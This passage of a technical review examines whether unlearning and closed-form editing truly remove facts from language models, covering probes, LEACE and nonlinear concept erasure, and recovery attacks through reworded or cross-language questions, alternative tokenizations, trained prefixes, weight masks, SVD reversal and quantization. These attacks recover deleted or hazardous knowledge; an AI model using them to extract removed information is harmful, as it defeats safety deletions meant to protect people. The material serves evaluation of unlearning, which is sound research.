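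One question in MUSE News is what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Three versions of Llama-2, each unlearned with a different method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. A probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, recovered 2005 from all three. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, substantial information reportedly remained readable in several layers of models that had passed the usual output tests.

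Splitting the forget set gives only partial protection. TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author. If an author's questions fall in both the training and test parts, the probe can learn about the author from the training questions and use this to answer the test questions. Assigning all of an author's questions to one part would prevent this, but the protocol does not require it.

The protocol also lacks a retrained model for comparison. In the transplant experiment, a retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens in TOFU's forgotten answers without having seen those answers. A probe that starts as a copy of the output head may get many of the same tokens right. The stag party question is better evidence than most because little in its wording points to 2005, but it is one example.

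These tests covered only unlearning methods that change the weights by iterative training, including NPO, SimNPO and RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random vector. The results therefore do not establish how much information a probe could read after a closed-form update such as ZeroUnlearn or GROM. Hidden states below the first edited layer do not change, so a probe there would read exactly as much as before. Above that layer, the amount depends on the target, the layers that follow and how well the collected keys match those in real prompts, so it would have to be measured.

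Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS, a method that trains the model to prevent probes at several layers at once from recovering the answers, while the probes keep training to recover them. On TOFU, PARS reduced one measure of leakage over 64 sampled answers by 82.7%. It needs iterative training because the probes adapt as the model changes, but a formula can replace that training when the only probes are linear.

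## Linear, nonlinear and distributed representations

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a closed-form formula for the smallest change to a set of hidden states that stops every linear probe from predicting a chosen concept. Whether this change also removes the information about the concept depends on how the hidden states encode it.

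### The formula and its theorem

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It needs a sample of hidden states x, each with a label z for the concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Let μ be the average hidden state, Σ the covariance matrix of x, and Σ_xz the covariances between the coordinates of x and the label. The whitening matrix A = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. LEACE replaces x with

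r(x) = x − A⁻¹PA(x − μ)

where P projects onto the columns of AΣ_xz. If the label has only two values, Σ_xz is a single column c, and the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

This closely resembles ROME's update, with Σ in place of the second moments of the stored keys. The covariance between r(x) and z is now c − c(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c), which is zero.

Zero covariance means that the average hidden state is the same for every value of the label. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a classifier's average loss on the examples with a given label is at least the loss at its average prediction for those examples. A linear classifier's average prediction depends only on the average hidden state, so it is the same for every label. A linear classifier therefore can't achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

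Suppose a secret z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the hidden state is (z + n, n). The covariance of the hidden state with z is c = (1, 0), and the hidden state's covariance matrix is Σ = (2, 1; 1, 1). LEACE returns (n, n), which contains no information about z. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also remove the secret, but the mean squared change to the hidden state would be 2 instead of 1.

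The edit succeeds completely here because the secret z only shifts the hidden state x along a fixed direction d. If x = n + zd, with n independent of z, then applying a linear map that sends d to zero gives a result that depends only on n, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can recover the secret from it.

The theorem covers the expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose 90% of one group has the value 0.1 and the rest have −0.9, while the other group has the same values with the signs reversed. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a threshold at zero identifies the group 90% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds for the sample used to fit the formula and does not automatically extend to new data.

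LEACE nevertheless works well in its intended setting. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### From hidden states to weights

LEACE edits hidden states while the model runs, but it can become a weight edit if the next operation is linear. Write the formula as r(x) = Mx + b, and suppose x is the normalised vector that enters an MLP. Then

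W_up r(x) = (W_up M)x + W_up b

so replacing W_up with W_up M and adding a constant vector has exactly the same effect. Every other matrix that takes the same vector as input needs the same change. This doesn't work across a nonlinear function or a normalisation step.

The folded edit changes what one layer receives, but the residual stream still carries the original vector to later layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased a concept at the input to every layer, fitting the layers in order as MEMIT does. When they erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the 7B LLaMA model, its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase was specific to erasing part-of-speech information, which the model evidently needed.

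Parts of speech and gender have a covariance with the hidden state because they vary from one input to the next. Marie Curie's birthplace does not vary within a single model, so it has no such covariance. An editor could label thousands of people by birthplace and erase the concept of birthplace, but this would also remove it for people in the retained data.

### When the averages match and the secret remains

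Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the secret is the sign of their product.

| Hidden state | Secret |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + |
| (−1, −1) | + |
| (1, −1) | − |
| (−1, 1) | − |

The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both values of the secret, so the covariance between the hidden state and the secret is already zero, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. A decoder that multiplies the two coordinates still recovers the secret every time, so the hidden state still contains one bit of information about the secret after the edit.

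The secret is still visible in the covariance between the two coordinates, which is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived a closed-form method, QLEACE, that makes both the averages and the covariance matrices equal across groups. This removes everything that a quadratic decoder could use, provided that each group's covariance matrix has an inverse. (In the example with values of ±1, they don't.)

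QLEACE applies a different map to each group, so it needs the label of every input and can't be implemented as a single weight matrix. The separate maps can also introduce new clues to the class, because pixel values lie within a box and each class's map turns that box into a different shape. When Quirke and Belrose trained ConvNeXt image classifiers on CIFAR-10 images edited this way, the networks eventually reached a lower loss than on the originals. They conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable. A variant that applies the same map to every input avoids the problem but leaves some quadratic information in place.

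A secret can remain in the representation even when the covariances are equal. If the secret is the sign of x₁x₂x₃, the averages and covariances already match, so QLEACE changes nothing. Secrets that depend on products of more coordinates can likewise survive any method that matches only a fixed number of moments.

### Nonlinear erasers and their costs

One response is to add products and other nonlinear functions of the coordinates as extra features, then erase the concept linearly from the larger set. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against decoders that are linear in those features. In their tests on BERT, nonlinear decoders could still recover gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier erasure methods were applied.

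Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. This measure is zero only when the two are independent. Decoders' accuracy in recovering the attribute fell to about chance level, but the representations also lost some useful information, especially when training did not use labels for the task the representations were meant to support.

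LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), uses a linear projection chosen to make the whole distribution of hidden states match across groups. The product example shows why this can also remove other information. Projecting the four points onto a line in the direction (a, b) gives the values ±(a + b) for one secret and ±(a − b) for the other, up to scale. These match only if a or b is zero, so the projection has to discard x₁ or x₂ entirely. On BERT's 768-dimensional representations, LEOPARD came close to removing gender only after deleting more than 600 dimensions.

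A newer method loses much less. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a new representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation and the attribute's value. Since the decoder already gets the attribute, the new representation doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages the encoder from including it.

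The table compares these methods on BERT representations of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time. The figures come from two papers that used different decoders, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
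| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is independent of the attribute, the representation keeps all information except the attribute. But the theorem assumes the independence that an editor would want to establish. They acknowledge that training may not achieve either condition. The theorem also assumes that all other information is independent of the attribute, but profession is not independent of gender.

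According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), perfect erasure can be achieved when there are finitely many possible hidden states and their distribution is known, but that distribution may be hard to estimate from limited data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear decoder from recovering the information without damaging the representation, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted within the hidden state.

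None of the successful nonlinear methods here is a closed-form weight update. LEOPARD's projection could be folded into a weight matrix, but finding it takes iterative training. The encoder and Obliviator add nonlinear networks that no single matrix can replace. All the tests concern attributes shared by many people, so they don't show how well such methods could remove a fact about one person, such as a birthplace.

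### One fact in many directions

A model may encode the same information along different directions in different contexts, even when a linear probe can read that information. Suppose it encodes a secret s, which is +1 or −1, as (s, 0) when the prompt is in English and as (0, s) when the prompt is in Polish. Deleting the first direction removes the secret from the English states but leaves it intact in the Polish ones.

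Fitting LEACE to an equal mixture of both languages does not remove the secret. It finds c = (½, ½) and removes only that direction. The English state becomes (s/2, −s/2) and the Polish one becomes (−s/2, s/2). The average state over the mixture is zero for both values of s, so the theorem holds. But anyone who knows the language of the prompt can recover s from the sign of the first coordinate. To remove the secret, the editor has to delete both directions.

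He and colleagues found this kind of leakage in real image models. In one test, they used LEACE to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, while keeping the representations useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

They also prove that when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, a linear edit can't equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis without losing the diagnosis. Suppose the averages do match within each diagnosis, and call them m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the others. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without one. The overall averages for the two tube groups then differ by

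(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

If π₁ and π₀ differ, this can be zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then a linear classifier can't make the diagnosis either. The alternative formula from He and colleagues equalises the averages within each diagnosis, but the diagnosis itself still reveals something about the tube.

The same conflict could arise in a language model. An editor may want to hide which people were born in Warsaw but preserve the model's information about which people are Polish. Matching the average representations of people born in Warsaw and everyone else could damage the representation of nationality and still leave it possible to tell which Poles were born in Warsaw.

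### Many facts in one direction

An editor who deletes more directions to catch every copy will also hit other knowledge. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features share directions, an arrangement called superposition. For example, three features can fit in two dimensions if they point 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Deleting the first coordinate removes f₁ completely. It also turns f₂ into (0, 0.87) and f₃ into (0, −0.87). Each is still recognisable by itself, but when both are present their sum, which was (−1, 0) before the edit, is now the zero vector, the same as when neither is present.

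Such overlap also causes least-squares edits such as ROME to disturb other facts. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) identifies this overlap as the reason long series of such edits fail.

Deleting a few directions is enough only if those directions contain all the sensitive information and little else. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that methods that edit selected subspaces or neurons usually assume the sensitive information is concentrated there. ZeroUnlearn's projection relies on a similar assumption about the directions of the old outputs.

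### Rewording the question

Rewording a question is a simple way to test whether an edit reached more than one route to a fact. Lin and colleagues did this with reworded versions of the 1,000 Multi-CounterFact questions they had used on Llama-3.2. The table gives the forget scores.

| Method | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.10 | 19.60 |
| MEMIT | 13.80 | 14.45 |
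| AlphaEdit | 1.40 | 10.20 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.00 | 5.10 |

AlphaEdit removed only about half of the answers to the reworded questions, and ZeroUnlearn-GD removed about three quarters. Its score of zero on the original questions therefore overstates how much it removed, even judged by the model's outputs alone.

One likely reason is that changing the words before the name produces a key that only partly overlaps with the one used in the edit. On ZsRE, where ZeroUnlearn-GD left most of the original answers in place, rewording barely affected the scores (25.29 and 25.22).

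### Reversing the question

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, edited facts in one direction and then tested them in reverse, with questions that started from the new answer. For example, they edited a model to output that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. After AlphaEdit changed Llama 3 8B, the model's answers matched the edit 98.45% of the time in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse.

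This is unsurprising because the edit changes the output for the key at "Paris", but the reversed question produces a key at "England", which the formula never used. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and proposes adding keys from both sides of the statement.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model could recall a new fact in reverse, not whether the old one survived, so their result is indirect evidence about forgetting. But a deletion aimed at the key for "Marie Curie" also targets only one direction. It may stop the model from completing "Marie Curie was born in" but leave it able to name a physicist born in Warsaw who won two Nobel Prizes.

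### Asking in another language

Research on forgetting across languages is more direct, though it has mostly tested iterative methods. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models facts in one language, applied unlearning in that same language, and tested the result across 174 combinations of language and script. On their scale, 0% access matches a model retrained without the facts and 100% matches the model before unlearning.

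| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 18.0% | 75.4% |

All three methods removed nearly all access to the forgotten information in the language used for unlearning. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data, transferred best to other languages, but partly because it overshot. When both the question and the answer were in another language, it made the forgotten answers less likely on average than in the retrained model.

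Changing only the script of a question could recover an unlearned answer. One question asked which genre an invented author mainly wrote in. Unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when this question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in the usual Hindi script.

Other studies also find partial transfer. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tested unlearning with NPO using each of eight languages as the reference, and in every case some knowledge survived in languages left out of the unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that forgetting transferred more between languages that seemed to share internal representations more strongly, with a correlation of 0.50. This fits the example with English and Polish directions, where an edit transfers only as far as the two directions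 overlap.

Closed-form updates should face the same limit, although these experiments did not test them. A Polish prompt's key may barely overlap with the keys that a least-squares update used, and its output may lie outside the directions that ZeroUnlearn deletes. An editor could collect keys and outputs in more languages, but would then have to change more directions and could damage more retained knowledge. Skow and colleagues saw a similar problem with iterative methods, where unlearning in every language did more damage to retained facts and to the models' ability to write in several languages.

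## Recovering the original facts from edited models

If an edited model no longer gives a fact in one language but still gives it in another, it has kept the fact. Researchers have also tried more general ways to recover original answers, such as altering the edited weights, changing the input or training the model further. In most of these tests, they edit a model to replace one answer with another, such as making it say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium, then count how often the original answer returns.

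### Stripping the edit out of the matrix

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components, each with a singular value that gives its size. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suspected that the largest components of an edited matrix consist mostly of the edit, because an edit has to be strong to override a model's usual answer. They deleted up to 15 of these components and ran the model with the rest, without using the original matrix or any information about the edited fact.

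The algebra of ROME shows why this can work. ROME adds a matrix raᵀ to W, where r is the new output minus the old one, and aᵀk = 1. If this addition is much larger than anything in W, the largest component of the edited matrix points almost exactly along u = r/‖r‖. Deleting that component is the same as multiplying the edited matrix on the left by I − uuᵀ, and

(I − uuᵀ)(W + raᵀ) = (I − uuᵀ)W

because I − uuᵀ maps r to zero. The edit disappears, and the original matrix returns with only one of its thousands of output directions missing.

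Losing that direction matters more when the edit is small. Suppose the old output was (0, 1) and the edit changed it to (10, 0). Removing the component along r gives (0.10, 0.99), which is almost the old output. If the edit had instead changed it to (1, 0), the result would be (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old output and the new one.

Youssef and colleagues tested 310 ROME edits in each of four models, one edit at a time. The table shows how often the model's next token matched the original model's.

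| Model | Nothing deleted | One component deleted | Best result | New answer still given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 0.3% | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.6% | 31.9% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest component points in nearly the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity is 0.20 and the edit is spread over several components, so deleting one of them removes little of the edit.

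The near-zero scores in the first column show that the edits had not failed. The best results are slightly inflated because the number of deleted components was chosen after seeing the scores. A matching token also does not always mean that a fact was recovered. For example, the original GPT-2 XL and the model after reversal both continued "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name", which counts as a success although neither model named a country.

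### Inferring the answer that an edit inserted

In a separate experiment, Youssef and colleagues tried to identify the new answer from the edited matrix alone, without a prompt. They trained another part of the model on 600 edited matrices, each paired with the answer that the edit had inserted, and tested it on held-out matrices. For ROME edits, the model identified the inserted answer 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy was still between 87% and nearly 100% for types of fact absent from the training set.

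This reveals what the editor inserted without recovering the original fact. If the editor had made the model answer "unknown", the method would at best reveal the word "unknown". It could still help an attacker establish that somebody had edited the model. Youssef and colleagues also found that deleting large components from a matrix changed the model's predictions more if the matrix had been edited. In GPT-J, varying the number of deleted components produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of the same text with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original.

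### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole components removes every edit in the matrix. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits. Their method shrinks individual entries of the singular vectors instead of deleting the vectors. It needs the subject and relation of each chosen fact, but not the old answer or the original model. Its guide is the cruder model produced by deleting all the large components.

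Each model received 100 edits, 50 of which were then reversed. The table gives the share of CounterFact prompts on which the model's next token matched the original model's, before and after the reversal. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many of the changed predictions the method restored, assuming that predictions that matched before the reversal still matched after it.

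| Model | Editing method | Before reversal | After reversal | Changed predictions restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 21% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 47% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 33% | 84% | 76% |
| Mistral | ROME | 31% | 84% | 77% |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 24% | 62% | 50% |
| Mistral | AlphaEdit | 33% | 55% | 33% |
| Llama 3 | ROME | 28% | 76% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | MEMIT | 21% | 59% | 48% |
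| Llama 3 | AlphaEdit | 26% | 50% | 32% |

The "before" column shows the share of predictions that the edits had never changed. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, this was about a quarter, so the 50% result does not mean that the method recovered half the facts. The method also damaged some of the edits it was supposed to keep. On Llama 3, predictions stayed the same for 84% of those edits with ROME but only 57% with AlphaEdit.

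The old answers are harder to restore after AlphaEdit than after ROME, at least with this method. This could be because AlphaEdit removes more, or only because its changes are less concentrated in the largest components.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether edits to different facts are similar enough that a way of undoing some would also undo others. They looked for a single mask, a set of matrix entries to set to zero, that would reverse many unrelated edits. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations.

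The mask removed 10% of the entries in the matrix that ROME edited in GPT-2 XL. On the unseen edits, the model then ranked the original answer above the inserted one 82% of the time, up from 0.2% before masking. Its top prediction matched the original model's 77% of the time, up from 1%. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, this match rate ranged from 60% to 78%.

The second score is better evidence. The first compares only two answers, so a model with no information about the fact might still pick the true one about half the time. Matching the original model's top prediction by chance is much less likely.

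Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edit writes an exaggerated signal into the residual stream, and later attention layers give that signal so much weight that the original fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the size of the signal shows in the average output probabilities, which were 0.045 for the original model's own answers and 0.87 for the inserted answers after a ROME edit. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%, so the masked entries help make edits as well as maintain them.

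The mask cannot show where the old facts are stored. They may remain in the edited matrix, obscured by the added update, or in other layers whose effect the edit had overridden. In either case, the edit would fail the recovery standard.

### Changing the input and leaving the weights alone

If a method changes the weights to restore an old answer, one can object that the change put the answer there. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, kept every weight of the edited model fixed. They instead trained a single prefix for all the facts, made of 16 vectors that enter the model before the prompt as if they were 16 extra tokens. They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others.

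With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of the held-out facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods. The shared mask of Holmov and colleagues averaged 73% in the same tests. The edits had succeeded on 85% to 97% of the held-out facts, so failed edits can explain only a small part of the result. A prefix trained on one editing method also worked on models edited with the others, averaging between 74% and 83%. When the researchers restricted the prefix to ordinary text, which a user could type, it recovered 49%.

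The formulas suggest how a prefix could get around an edit. ROME shifts the output for a key q by r multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹q/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The shift is complete when q = k and shrinks as q moves away from k, as measured by C⁻¹. Text at the start of a prompt changes the hidden state at "Curie" and therefore q. In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix cut the length of the shift by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

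This cannot be the whole explanation, because the shift shrank by similar amounts for facts that the prefix failed to recover. For those facts, the original answer may have depended on a match between the prompt and the stored key that the prefix also disturbed.

The prefix did especially well where selective reversal had done badly. On Llama 3 after AlphaEdit, it matched the original model's prediction for 85% of the held-out facts, while Jiang and colleagues had reached only 50%. The two tests differed in the number of edits and other details, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to treat one failed attack as evidence that a fact has been removed.

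A related attack changes how the prompt is split into tokens and needs no trained prefix. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits, and someone running a downloaded model can supply one of those instead. This changes the keys without changing the words. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that 38.6% of the alternative splits they tried brought back the answer from before the edit, across five models and six editing and unlearning methods. By comparing answers from several splits, the attack placed the old answer among five candidates 74.5% of the time, without access to the original model or its training data.

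An editor can respond by including the successful splits in the next edit. This reduced the number of splits that worked but also changed more of the model's knowledge about neighbouring facts.

### Guessing, and help from the original model

Most of these scores measure agreement with the original model, whether or not the original model was right. This is reasonable for testing whether an edit can be reversed, but less suitable for measuring how much private information an attacker would obtain, because some of the restored predictions are wrong and others, like the continuation about the Evaporators, contain no fact.

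Another concern is that both methods used the original model and its answers in training. Holmov and colleagues trained their mask to favor the original answers and to stay close to the original model's predictions, and Baser and colleagues trained the prefix on the same kinds of information. The answers to the held-out facts were not in the training data, so neither the mask nor the prefix could have copied them. But both could have learned more general patterns, such as which languages or countries the original model tends to name when its predictions are uncertain. This is easier for the mask because its training and test facts came from the same ten relations.

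The original model's predictions do not seem essential for recovering the facts. When Baser and colleagues trained the prefix only to make the original answers likely, recovery from MEMIT edits was still 79% in GPT-2 XL, 75% in GPT-J and 82% in Llama 3, compared with 79%, 80% and 84% for the full method. An attacker would still need the original answers to some of the edited facts, but these may be easy to get if an editor has removed public and private facts together.

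The prefix also helped unedited models, raising the average share of factual prompts they answered correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. Part of its effect must therefore be a general improvement in recall, perhaps because it teaches the model to give the answer immediately instead of continuing the sentence in some other plausible way.

Guessing is still unlikely to explain most of the 80%, because the prefix had to reproduce the original model's first choice for a thousand different subjects. But how much guessing contributed is unknown. Researchers could measure this by training a prefix in the same way on a model that had never learned the facts, a test Baser and colleagues do not report. Invented people with random birthdays would be an easier control, because a name would give no clue to the date.

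### Replacing a fact and deleting one

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have to make the model give a new answer, which they can do without erasing the old one. Someone correcting an outdated fact may not care whether the old answer remains in the weights. The reversal experiments are therefore strong evidence that such edits do not overwrite the original fact, but less direct evidence about updates designed for unlearning, which use a neutral target or none.

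No published study appears to have tested GROM or ZeroUnlearn with fine-tuning on related facts or with a trained prefix. The prefix experiments tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three other editing methods that build on the same formulas. The results for these related methods, and the algebra, still give some idea of what to expect from GROM and ZeroUnlearn.

GROM adds a matrix to W, as ROME does. Under representation corruption, every column of D is the same vector cu, so the update is

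P = c(w_f/s) u (X_f1)ᵀA⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones. This is a rank-one matrix, however many examples are in the forget set. One further change to the matrix could cancel it for all of them. Whether P is large enough to dominate the edited matrix, as ROME's update does in GPT-2 XL, would have to be measured. Token suppression uses a different direction for each suppressed token, so its update usually has many components and would be harder to isolate.

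ZeroUnlearn should resist this kind of reversal better. Its edited matrix cannot produce any output in the directions of the old forget outputs, and deleting the matrix's largest components cannot restore those directions. A prefix cannot restore them at the edited layer either, because the guarantee covers every key. But a prefix could strengthen the contributions of the layers and attention heads that ZeroUnlearn leaves unchanged. On most collections of facts, these still produce the original answer even without a prefix.

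For deletion itself, the closest existing evidence is the attack by Patil and colleagues, which read facts deleted with ROME from the hidden states.

### Training on some of the forgotten facts

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than a prefix because it can change every weight, but the tester must make sure that it recovers old information instead of teaching the facts again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed dividing the forgotten facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group does not help anyone guess the other. The tester trains the unlearned model on the first group and then tests it on the second. If the information is gone from the weights, accuracy on the second group should stay low.

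The researchers used four sets of facts: the years of major events, general-knowledge questions divided by subject, hazardous-knowledge questions with duplicates removed, and random birthdays. The birthdays are the cleanest case because the researchers generated the names and years themselves and taught them to the model before unlearning, and because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's.

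According to the summary in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, none of the methods came close to halving the model's accuracy on the second group after this training. The post compares current unlearning to training a model to refuse. The methods were gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. All three are iterative, so the experiment set a standard for closed-form updates to meet but did not test any.

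A commenter on the post wondered whether the test is too strict, because perfect removal of everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little new training would make the rest "fall into place". Roger, who wrote the post, replied that information is not safely gone if someone can easily rebuild it from the shape of the hole. ZeroUnlearn leaves a fairly literal hole, since the directions missing from its edited matrix are those of the old outputs.

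The opposite error is also possible, because a low score after one kind of fine-tuning may reflect the choice of settings. Some methods try to make a model resist fine-tuning. According to the discussion, one of them failed when the attacker chose a better learning rate, and another failed when the attacker trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Boglioni and colleagues later ran a test of this kind. The only closed-form editor they included, AlphaEdit, had caused so little forgetting that its result provides almost no evidence about whether closed-form removal lasts.

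### Rounding the weights

Companies often round a model's weights to lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. At 4 bits, each weight in a block can take only 16 values. Zhang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that this rounding alone can bring back content that unlearning seemed to have removed.

Batorski and colleagues repeated the test on MUSE with GROM and SimNPO. Lower scores mean less recall of the forget set.

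| Model | News, verbatim recall, full precision → 4 bits | Books, verbatim recall, full precision → 4 bits | Books, knowledge, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.29 → 45.8 | 99.56 → 94.5 | 58.32 → 36.2 |
| Retrained | 20.75 → 19.7 | 14.30 → 14.1 | 28.90 → 24.5 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 → 38.7 | 0.00 → 72.5 | 0.00 → 34.0 |
| GROM | 15.68 → 13.5 | 2.40 → 2.9 | 36.89 → 29.4 |

When the weights are rounded to 4 bits, SimNPO's apparent forgetting largely disappears. Its membership score on News moves to −99.8, the same as the unedited model's at 4 bits, so an attacker could identify the forgotten articles as easily as with the unedited model. GROM's forgetting scores barely change, except that its knowledge of the books falls, as it does in the unedited and retrained models. GROM does lose some useful knowledge, with its score on the retained Books data falling from 65.56 to 45.1,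 though the unedited model's score falls nearly as far.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain the difference by comparing the size of the weight changes with the gaps between the values that rounding permits. In the MLP weights of Llama-3.1, the smallest gap is about 0.00084. Iterative methods spread their changes over billions of weights, and the average change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap. A weight that moves by 0.000002 has about a one in 420 chance of rounding to a different value. The unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the original once both are rounded.

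They also derive a limit on how large the changes can be without harming the retained data. If an update may raise the retained loss by at most ε, and it changes n weights whose average sensitivity is F, the typical change in each weight is at most

√(2ε/(nF))

Changing a hundredth as many weights therefore allows each one to change ten times as much. On MUSE, GROM edits the down-projections of four layers, which hold about 2.7% of the weights in a Llama-2 model of this size. By this formula, restricting the edit to those weights would alone make each change about six times larger, which is not enough to close a gap of 47 times or more.

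The rest must come from the strength of the edit. A closed-form update can make large changes with little damage in directions that the retained keys hardly use, and A⁻¹ amplifies the update in those directions. The edit can also be made stronger by allowing more damage, as with GROM on News.

Batorski and colleagues conclude from the 4-bit results that GROM "removes the targeted content rather than hiding it" in small weight changes. The evidence supports only the claim that the changes are too large for rounding to undo. Large changes can also hide content. For example, adding one large vector to every forget output would survive rounding but still be reversible. ROME's updates, too, are large and concentrated, which allowed Youssef and colleagues to find and delete them.

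Sadhu and colleagues treat surviving quantization and structural erasure as separate requirements. They need to, because one step in their own method, MANSU, ensures only the first. After training, this step enlarges any change in the selected weights that is smaller than the gap between quantization levels, so that the change survives rounding. It would work equally well on a change that removed nothing.

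One proposed score for erasure measures how much the selected connections' influence on the answer has changed since before unlearning. A score near zero means that the model still relies on those connections to produce the answer, which is strong evidence that the information has not been removed. A high score means that the connections no longer influence the answer as they did, but the information could still reach the output through other connections or remain in weights that the model no longer uses.

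Rounding does not always bring forgotten content back, even after iterative unlearning. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) unlearned facts by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on a Llama-3 model already stored at 4 bits. Simulated 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2.8% to 26.2% after gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% after GradDiff. The recovery did not appear when they merged the adapter into the model before rounding.

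They also describe 8-bit rounding as harmless, because every method scored zero on the facts meant to be forgotten. But some of those methods had failed to unlearn and scored around 60% at full precision. Harmless rounding should have left their scores near 60%, so the zeros suggest that the simulated rounding damaged the models or the measurement. Their version of AlphaEdit also failed to unlearn, so it provides no evidence about how closed-form edits behave.

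### The same formula in image generators

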